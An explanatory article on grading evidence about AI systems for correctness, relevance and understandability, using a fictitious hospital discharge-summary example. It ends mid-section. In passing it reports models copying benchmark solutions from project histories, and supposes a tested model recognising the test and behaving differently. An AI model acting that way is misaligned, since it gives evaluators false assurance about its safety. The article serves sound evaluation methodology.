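# Rating evidence about AI systems for correctness, relevance and understandability

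## Claims, evidence and the three things a rating can grade

Evidence rating means grading a test result, a proof or an expert's judgement by how far a decision can rely on it. Doctors grade clinical studies this way, and intelligence analysts grade their sources. For AI systems, evidence rating is part of assurance, the work of giving other people justified confidence in a claim about a system. A hospital that buys an AI system usually cannot inspect it fully, so it has to base its decisions on what other people have measured or proved.

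A single grade such as "good evidence" is not much help, because evidence can fail in different ways. The reported result may be false, which is a failure of correctness. It may be true but have little to do with the claim, which is a failure of relevance. Or it may be true and relevant, but the people who must decide cannot follow it or check it, which is a failure of understandability.

### Claims, evidence and the assurance case

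A claim is a statement about a system that someone wants to rely on, together with its conditions of use. Evidence is whatever people offer to support the claim, such as a test result, a proof, a measurement, a record or an expert's opinion. An argument connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating.

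A constructed example will make this concrete; the hospital and all its figures are fictitious. The hospital is considering an AI system that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that go to a patient's family doctor after a hospital stay. The claim is that, among patients with a drug allergy, fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 omits or misstates it. The hospital has three pieces of evidence:

- E1 is a machine-checked proof (a computer has verified every step) that the summary copies the record's structured allergy field exactly. But 30% of allergies appear only in free-text notes.
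- E2 is the vendor's test on 3,000 synthetic patient records, with no errors.
- E3 is a pilot of 400 real summaries, which the hospital's own pharmacists checked. They found 1 error.

The worry behind the claim is realistic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 47% of the summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023, had clinically relevant omissions, although the average potential harm was low. The paper also describes a subtler fault, where "possible drug reaction" in the record becomes "drug allergy" in the summary. The hospital has to decide whether that change misstates an allergy before anyone counts errors. Otherwise, the vendor and the pharmacists may count different things.

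An assurance case sets out in writing how the evidence supports the claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that an assurance claim is true. An assurance case for a safety claim, such as the allergy claim, is usually called a "safety case". The aerospace, rail and nuclear power industries use assurance cases. Narrower claims jointly support a single top claim, and the branching continues until every claim at the bottom rests on evidence or on an openly stated assumption.

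The hospital might divide its patients into those whose allergy is in the structured field and those whose allergy is only in the notes. The proof applies only to the first group. Suppose that the field is always right and that each patient has one allergy. The proof then rules out errors for 70% of patients, and the system can err on up to 1 in 300 of the rest before the overall error rate reaches 1 in 1,000. All the remaining risk is therefore in the second group, and only the vendor's test and the pilot can provide evidence about it.

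The division into two groups also needs a defence, because it could miss a patient whose allergy only their daughter knows about. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use the term side-claim for a condition such as "the two groups include every patient with a drug allergy". They want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the higher claim must be true as well. They argue that a step whose lower claims merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion has a gap that may contain a safety flaw.

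That is hard to do for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby have conventional systems such as flight control in mind, while Lee and colleagues think safety arguments for AI tend to rely more on induction and statistics, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since one can write the uncertainty into the claim as a rate, as the hospital does, and keep the logic above it strict. But someone still has to judge how well the evidence at the bottom supports that rate.

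### Three separate properties

Correctness is the degree to which a reported result is true of what people actually measured or proved. The vendor's result is correct if the 3,000 summaries contained no errors, even if the synthetic records look nothing like real ones. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) mentions two ordinary ways for a software test to go wrong. The test oracle, which decides whether an output is right, may be faulty, or the tester may have run the wrong version of the system. If the vendor tests last year's version and reports the result as this year's, the report is incorrect. Saying which version it tested would make the report correct, though less relevant to the system for sale.

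Correctness is also different from consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI-produced information in public services, found that configurations of the same model with similar accuracy gave different labels to about a quarter of questions. An accuracy figure can therefore be correct even when many of the answers behind it depend on the model's settings. Configurations can also agree on a wrong answer.

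Relevance is how much a measurement or proof bears on the claim under its conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby retell the classic example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The counts were correct, but they came only from planes that had survived, so planes with heavy engine damage were mostly missing. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines instead.

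Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to separate a claim about "something measured" (where the returning planes had holes) from a claim about "something useful" (where armour would save planes). Correctness concerns the measured claim, and relevance concerns the step from it to the useful claim. Their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), normally gives the measured claim a probability of 1, because that claim should only state what the evidence is, though the report allows a separate estimate. This works for a claim as modest as "the vendor's script reported no errors", but "the summaries contained no errors" can easily be false, which seems a good reason to grade correctness separately.

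Many results about AI systems are true but have little relevance to the claims they are used to support. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Language models did well on the scenarios when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their normal resources. Even a correct score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence for a claim about patients who consult it.

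Understandability is the degree to which a named audience can say what the evidence shows, what it does not show, and how to check it. The audience must be named because the same proof may be clear to a logician and opaque to a hospital's medicines committee. Understandability is judged by what these people can do rather than by how confident they feel. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, points to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Reviewers may then mistake a document's fluency and coherence for their own grasp of the subject. Bloomfield adds that even when software is proved correct, decision-makers need to know whether the proof's models apply, and specialists need a way to tell them.

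Evidence can rate high on any one of correctness, relevance and understandability while rating low on the other two. Suppose the vendor proves that its program never reads outside its own memory, and a computer checks the proof. The result is about as correct as a result can be, but it is barely relevant to allergies, and a pharmacist couldn't follow the forty thousand lines of proof script.

Or suppose the hospital runs the test it needs on its own patients' records, where allergies are recorded in free-text notes. The checking script counts a blank allergy line as correct, so the reported error rate is far too low. The results are a spreadsheet of unexplained codes, and nobody on the committee can spot the mistake. This evidence is relevant, but it is neither correct nor understandable.

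Evidence can be understandable without being correct or relevant. Suppose a vendor claims in a one-page note that no ward complained about an allergy error in six months, attaches the complaints log, and explains how to search it. A committee member searches the log and finds two complaints, so the claim is false. The member also notices that most errors would never lead to a complaint, which makes the claim nearly irrelevant. The committee could find both problems in ten minutes because the note was so easy to check.

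### Strength

None of this measures the strength of evidence, which is how far the evidence should move belief in the claim if it is taken as correct and relevant. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* similarly distinguishes confidence in the evidence itself from how strongly it supports the argument. Its example is a complex algorithm with both a formal proof and test results. The proof gives stronger support than the tests if it is correct, but its correctness has to be judged separately.

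Strength is about movement, so a high final level of confidence can mislead. An assessor who was already 95% sure of a claim will still be sure after reading a worthless report. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare belief before and after the evidence. One of the measures they discuss, which I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value of zero means that the evidence does not discriminate between the two.

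The hospital's pilot turns out to be surprisingly weak by this standard. Compare a system that errs once in 1,000 summaries, right at the edge of the claim, with one that errs once in 200, five times too often. If all 400 patients in the pilot had a drug allergy, the chance of finding exactly 1 error is about 27% for either system. The ratio is roughly 1 and its logarithm roughly 0. The pharmacists' work may be correct, relevant and easy to follow, and it still cannot tell an acceptable system from this unacceptable one. (It does count heavily against a system that errs once in 50, for which the chance would be about 0.25%.)

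If every synthetic record in the vendor's test contains an allergy, the system that errs once in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 3,000, and the one that errs once in 200 has about 3 chances in 10 million. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against the worse system, assuming that errors occur about as often on synthetic records as on real ones. The strength of the evidence then depends on the test's relevance, which a bigger synthetic test would not improve.

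### Published relatives of the three-way split

No published standard appears to grade exactly these three properties. The three-way split combines ideas from safety engineering, formal verification, medicine and intelligence analysis.

The most similar method is probably that of Nair and colleagues, in which assessors grade, from poor to excellent, the factors that make evidence trustworthy and appropriate to the claim. They start from a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but comprehensibility is not one of their two main headings. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing about autonomous vehicles, also ask for confidence that evidence is trustworthy and relevant, and warn that evidence about evidence needs its own evidence, potentially without end. Pearce's *A Technical Overview of the Evidence Framework Approach* (2018), from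 the UK's defence research laboratory, grades five factors, including relevance, and has a separate table for the validity of the methods.

Mukundan and colleagues divide validity into three questions: whether an output means what people take it to mean, whether the study supports the claimed relationship, and whether the finding holds in the intended setting. They add transparency, so that outsiders can scrutinise all three. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes whether code is correct against its specification from whether a system is fit for its purpose in the world.

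On understandability, the Royal Society (2014) asked that scientific data be intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them and assessable for reliability. The definitions reproduced in *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics* add that different audiences need the data in different forms. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, want assurance cases written in plain and, where possible, non-technical language. Bloomfield goes furthest, proposing that participants in a decision write down what they understand so that others can challenge it.

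### Scales, anchors and calibration

Most ratings of evidence use an ordinal scale, whose levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. On a scale from 0 to 4, a vendor might need an afternoon of paperwork to get from 1 to 2 and a year-long trial to get from 3 to 4. A 4 is better than a 2, but calling it twice as good would be meaningless. Ratings are therefore awkward to combine, and practice varies. Pearce adds the levels up, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the weakest stage's grade as the overall grade.

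Each number on the scale needs an anchor, which is a written description of what that level means. For correctness, an anchor might read "someone independent of the vendor repeated the test and got the same result". A vague phrase is not enough, because people can interpret it differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that this happened with the phrase "fair chance" during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and that the confusion contributed to a major strategic failure.

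Calibration can mean adjusting the anchors until different raters give the same evidence the same level, or checking that results with higher ratings hold up more often. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose every pharmacist in the hospital gives vendor tests a 4 for correctness, and half of those results fail when someone repeats the tests. The pharmacists agree perfectly, but a result they rate 4 has only an even chance of holding up. The hospital could measure their agreement in an afternoon with a dozen pieces of evidence. To find out how often results rated 4 hold up, it would have to keep its old ratings and check later which results survived.

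## Correctness: whether the reported result is true

The vendor's finding of no errors in 3,000 summaries (E2) could be wrong even if the vendor is honest. The script may compare the summaries with a faulty list of allergies, or miss errors that a pharmacist would catch. The test records may have been in the model's training data. A second run might produce different summaries, and the vendor may have reported only its best run. Published audits have found faults like these in tests that AI developers were already relying on.

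### Wrong answer keys and faulty test code

Most tests of AI systems compare outputs with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. The model's developers then audited their own Arabic tests and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), including 18.2% of the items in one test, MedAraBench.

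These mistakes tend to last because developers rarely revisit labels after release, and they copy old labels into new tests, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). The paper uses a statistical model of which AI models get which items right to flag items that may have bad labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

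Even with a correct key, a script can mark right answers wrong if it matches them too strictly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), exact matching treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Another key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Fixing such cases raised one model's measured accuracy by four points and another's by three.

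Defects in a test dataset can raise or lower a model's score. RVL-CDIP is a large collection of scanned documents for testing classifiers, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong. Correcting them raises measured accuracy. Most of the documents also carry an identification code that gives clues to the correct label, and a classifier that reads only the codes is 69% accurate. Removing the codes lowers measured accuracy. These effects don't simply add up, so nobody can correct a published score by adjusting for each known defect separately. Each defect changes measured accuracy by several percentage points, while successive versions of one leading model differ by less than one.

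Tests of programming ability have the same trouble. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, and a fix is accepted if it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems before release, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that the company later audited. In one of these, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name.

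OpenAI picked those 138 problems because its o3 model did not reliably solve them. An audit like this finds tests that reject good work, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad work, because nobody reviews the solutions that passed. The *Jais 3* audit has a similar limitation because the developers reviewed only items that at least one strong model got "wrong". They would have missed a false answer in the key if every model gave the same answer.

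Some tests accept bad work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Its human reviewers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while its AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that leniency was the most common fault. One task was to let people register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one.

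The hospital should worry more about lenient tests than strict ones. A script that rejected good summaries would make the vendor's product look bad, so the vendor would soon investigate. The vendor has little reason to investigate a script that accepts bad summaries.

### Answers seen in training

A model that has seen the test answers in training can pass without solving anything. The number of passes is then true, but a report that the model "solved" those problems is false. (Whether solving them would show real programming skill is a question of construct validity, which belongs with relevance.)

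OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter missing from the task description, yet the model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which software version introduced it. Models can also find answers during the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

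One way to check whether a model has memorised a test's answers is to correct the errors in the answer key and score the model again. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for a test in which models decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A model that had memorised the old key would keep giving the old, wrong answers, so its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels changed. GPT-5.5's accuracy on those 211 items rose, with 190 going from marked wrong to marked right and 5 going the other way. The new labels did not exist when the model was trained, so it can't have memorised them, although having seen the sentences before might still have helped.

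It is suspicious when a model agrees with a benchmark's wrong labels much more often than similar models do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. That model was probably either trained on the labels or tuned too closely to the test.

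### Repeated runs and selective reporting

A language model may answer the same question differently next time, even if the answer key is perfect and the model has never seen the test. Louise Yorke's *Beyond accuracy*, the study of public services from November 2026, measured how often this happens. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning. Yorke also ran the default configuration five times, unchanged, at temperature zero, a setting meant to make outputs as repeatable as possible.

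Pairs of these unchanged runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 65 questions (5.4%) changed label at least once. Changing the configuration had a larger effect. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 17.9% of questions got the human coders' label under some configurations but not others. Part of the difference between the two sets of runs may have come from changes to the model, because the unchanged runs took place about five months after the others.

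On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may be wrong about some of these, since a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble could reasonably count as crime or as social welfare. But the eight configurations are versions of one model, so their errors are not independent, and their agreement is weak evidence of who is right.

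Yorke then showed how easily selecting questions can raise a score. All eight configurations agreed on 908 questions. When Yorke kept only those, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. The 79.0% is correct only for those 908 questions, not for the whole set. The selection also removed half of the questions about public lands, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

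A report can also mislead by leaving out what it counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The harm rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses, is therefore missing. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

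### What a test without failures shows

Suppose now that the vendor's script works and the vendor has reported everything. Zero errors in 3,000 summaries still does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the system errs on a fraction p of summaries, the chance that n independent summaries all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

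(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the hospital believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

For E2, n is 3,000 and the bound is 0.0998%, just under the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. The vendor needed at least 2,995 clean summaries to support that claim, and a single error would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. The bound also covers only errors that the script can catch. If the script catches only half of all errors, the bound on the true error rate doubles to about 0.2%.

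When a test does find errors, the same reasoning gives a looser bound. For E3, the pilot with 1 error in 400, the bound is the error rate at which the pilot would have a 5% chance of finding at most one error. This is about 1.2%, or 1 in 85, compared with the 0.25% the pharmacists observed. The calculation assumes that all 400 patients had a drug allergy. If only 100 did, and the error was among those, the bound would be about 4.7%.

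All these figures assume independent trials, and synthetic records may not qualify. The vendor could have generated its 3,000 records from 300 templates, with ten near-copies of each, and a system that handles one copy well will probably handle the other nine. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of records per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The vendor's 3,000 records are then worth about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean run less informative. Running each record five times would have a similar problem, because 15,000 summaries of 3,000 records are not 15,000 independent trials.

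### The evidential ceiling

A correct report of a clean run may still be worth very little. Kaur's paper is mainly about red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. It defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a fixed testing budget. When the test is a fixed list of prompts, the result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean one, and it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

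Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Here p_u is the harm rate of an unsafe model, p_s is the rate of an acceptable one, and n is the number of prompts. A value of 1 means that the clean run gives no evidence about whether the model is unsafe or acceptable.

AdvBench, a well-known test, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ = 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would move from 50% to about 44%, and no other analysis of the same result could move them further. Cutting the odds tenfold would take a clean run of 4,602 prompts, or 458 if both models produced harm ten times as often. Rare harms are harder to rule out. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

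The formula assumes approximately independent prompts and a fixed rule for what counts as harm. A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful, which changes both rates. The result depends heavily on which two models the testers compare. Kaur assumes the acceptable model does half as much harm as the unsafe one because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. If the unsafe model did harm once in 200 prompts and the acceptable one once in 1,000, the same 520 clean prompts would cut the odds about eightfold. The 0.77 therefore shows how hard it is to tell two similar, low rates apart, not how informative a 520-prompt test is in general.

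Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to provoke harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at the lower rates above. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. To estimate the 90% figure, testers need to try their methods on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them. Even a published rate would be too optimistic if the model being tested recognised the test and behaved differently.

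### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A proof can show that a result holds for every input it covers, not just a tested sample. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or, increasingly, an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel works, the theorem is true exactly as written. For example, AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. Testing couldn't establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try.

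But the theorem may not describe everything that can go wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists what people must still trust: the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program uses.

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

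One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. The team found six bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though another tool caught the bad output. The team found no bugs in the verified middle section after about six years of computing time, although all the other compilers had bugs there.

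Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disks, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, despite searching for more than eight months. This is a small sample of research prototypes, but it is good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover.

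Some of the 16 bugs undermined the proofs themselves. When the underlying prover crashed, one build tool misinterpreted the message and reported success, even for programs that asserted something false. In another case, the team changed seven lines so that a server would carry out duplicate requests twice, and it still passed verification. Its developers replied that their specification had never guaranteed that duplicates would run only once, so the two sides still disagreed about what "correct" meant after the proof was finished.

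Newer software shows a similar pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked lean-zip with 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a crash in an unverified file reader and a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

The kernel can have bugs too. According to the software newsletter Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than every other way that verified code goes wrong. But AI may be making them easier to find. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to extracts skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug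 #14576*. Days earlier they had fixed another kernel bug, whose discovery Lean (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol".

A second, independently written kernel is a good defence, and Lean (2026) lists several. One of them, nanoda, did not share the bug behind the false disproof. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two kernels therefore protect well against honest mistakes but less well against someone trying to fool both. Another Lean bug, which came to light in September 2026, affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem that appeared with Lean's marks of approval because of this bug.

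For the hospital's proof (E1), a more ordinary and more likely problem is a settings file that points the vendor's program at the wrong field of the patient record. The program would copy that field perfectly, and the proof would still be valid. Shaw recalls a similar case, the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a flawed data file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code months earlier and released only data that night.

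### Anchors for correctness

The scale below is illustrative, like the hospital, and does not come from any standard.

| Level | Anchor for correctness |
|---|---|
| 0 | A bare assertion |
| 1 | A result without a method |
| 2 | A documented method and a stated error |
| 3 | An independently checked result with a stated bound |
| 4 | A machine-checked proof or an exhaustive check of every case |

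E1 gets a 4 because a computer has checked every step of the proof, and the reported result is only that the program copies one field exactly. The hospital should still ask someone outside the vendor to rerun the checker, read the theorem and confirm that the program in the proof is the one for sale. Level 4 covers a wide range of proofs, and the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme ranks verification methods more finely.

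E2 gets a 2. The vendor has described its test and reported its errors, but nobody else has rerun the script or read a sample of the summaries. The script could be too lenient in either of the ways described above without anyone outside the company knowing. If the pharmacists reread a good sample and got the same results as the script, a 3 would be reasonable.

E3 gets a 3 because the pharmacists do not work for the vendor, they read the summaries themselves, and the result has a bound of 1.2%. E2 rates lower, even though its bound is about twelve times tighter, because that bound depends on a script that only the vendor has checked, and the scale grades how far the hospital can trust the reported number.

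A result rated 3 can still turn out to be wrong. A score on SWE-bench Verified might well have received a 3 in 2024, before OpenAI's audit, because three experts had reviewed each problem. The hospital should date its ratings and lower them when someone finds a fault in the evidence.

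## Relevance: whether the result bears on the claim

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists rerun the vendor's test and also find no errors in 3,000 summaries. They would have good reason to believe the result, but the test used invented patients. The hospital wants to know about its own patients, and the result may not hold for them even if the test has no faults.

### Measured claims and useful claims

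Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases, treats the step from a measured claim, such as where the returning planes had bullet holes, to a useful claim, such as where armour would save planes, as a separate argument. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from software. The measured claim is that tests reached a demanding level of coverage, called MC/DC, and found no faults. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that can never run. The test results don't include the reason the second claim follows from the first, so Bloomfield and Rushby want a written justification for the step, which may cite an outside theory of what such tests can show.

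For E2, the measured claim is that the vendor's script found no allergy errors in 3,000 summaries of synthetic records. The useful claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries for the hospital's allergy patients will contain an allergy error. To infer the second from the first, the hospital has to accept that the script and the pharmacists count the same things as errors, that the synthetic records resemble real ones, and that the vendor tested the version now on sale. It also has to accept that the test covers misstated allergies as well as missing ones, and that the system behaves the same way in a test as on a ward.

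A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of this. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. Suppose someone notices that every synthetic record keeps the allergy in the structured field. This undercuts E2 without rebutting the claim, because the system may handle free-text notes well, but the vendor's test could not have shown whether it does.

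### Confirmation measures

Good's measure, from wartime codebreaking, is one of a family called confirmation measures, which put a number on how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use another, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which works with the same two probabilities:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

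For the vendor's clean run, a system that errs once in 10,000 summaries can represent a true claim, and one that errs once in 200 can represent a false claim. If synthetic records cause errors as often as real ones, the better system has a 74% chance of a clean run and the worse one has about 3 chances in 10 million, so the measure is almost exactly 1.

But perhaps the test would find no problem however badly the system treated real patients. The table shows how the measure changes as this becomes more likely.

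| Chance that the test is blind | Chance of a clean run, better system | Chance of a clean run, worse system | Kemeny–Oppenheim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0.00003% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 77% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The clean run would multiply the odds in favour of the better system by about 2.5 million, but even a 10% doubt reduces that factor to less than eight. More synthetic records of the same kind could never raise it above ten, because the worse system would still pass one time in ten.

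The hospital would learn more from testing real free-text notes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which discusses these measures for the most advanced AI models, notes that a second piece of evidence adds more weight when it is surprising or diverse relative to the first. A clean batch of real notes would largely remove the doubt, unlike another clean batch from the same generator, which would surprise nobody.

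The 10% is a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend exact numbers in most cases, and think that assessors get much of the benefit by judging the probabilities as low, medium or high. Either way, assessors have to ask how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

### The wrong property

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people take it to measure. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer sees a low forecast, decides that the applicant lacks diligence and rejects them. The forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers.

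More data of the same kind wouldn't help the employer choose between two explanations that predict exactly the same observations. The employer would need information from another source about why people leave.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this problem is in tests of language models. It reviews 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the key.

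Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever datasets were at hand, and another 27% took some of them that way. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. 21.1% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, so a model could lose marks for formatting when the test was meant to measure something else.

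These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers read each of 46 articles and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also can't show how many of the benchmarks measure the wrong property. But a reader shouldn't assume that a benchmark's creators have checked whether it measures the right one.

One way to check is to compare scores from different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that convergent validity requires benchmarks for the same ability, such as MATH and FrontierMath for mathematical reasoning, to give scores that rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires mathematics scores to track scores for unrelated abilities less closely. Neither check is conclusive, since, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, several indicators may agree because they share a bias. For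 example, an employee's ratings and promotions might match only because the same manager decided both.

### The wrong setting or users

A result has external validity if it carries over to the people, places and times involved in the system's actual use. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues, in which an AI system detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It agreed closely with ophthalmologists, and the disease has visible signs in the retina, so construct validity is not a serious worry. Mukundan and colleagues accept the study as evidence that the system can detect the disease in such photographs. They want more evidence before a clinic uses it to guide referrals, because the clinic may have poorer images or different patients.

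Sometimes a system does well on a test by picking up cues peculiar to the setting. Mukundan and colleagues cite systems for reading X-rays whose performance varied between sites. Developers usually test a system on a random portion of their data that they kept out of training, which would not reveal the problem because that portion contains the same cues.

Relevance also depends on which people the evidence covers. An employer can usually check a hiring system only against the people it hired, which leaves out everyone it turned away. The experiment with ten medical scenarios showed that a model that does well alone may do much less well when members of the public use it.

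### An older version of the system

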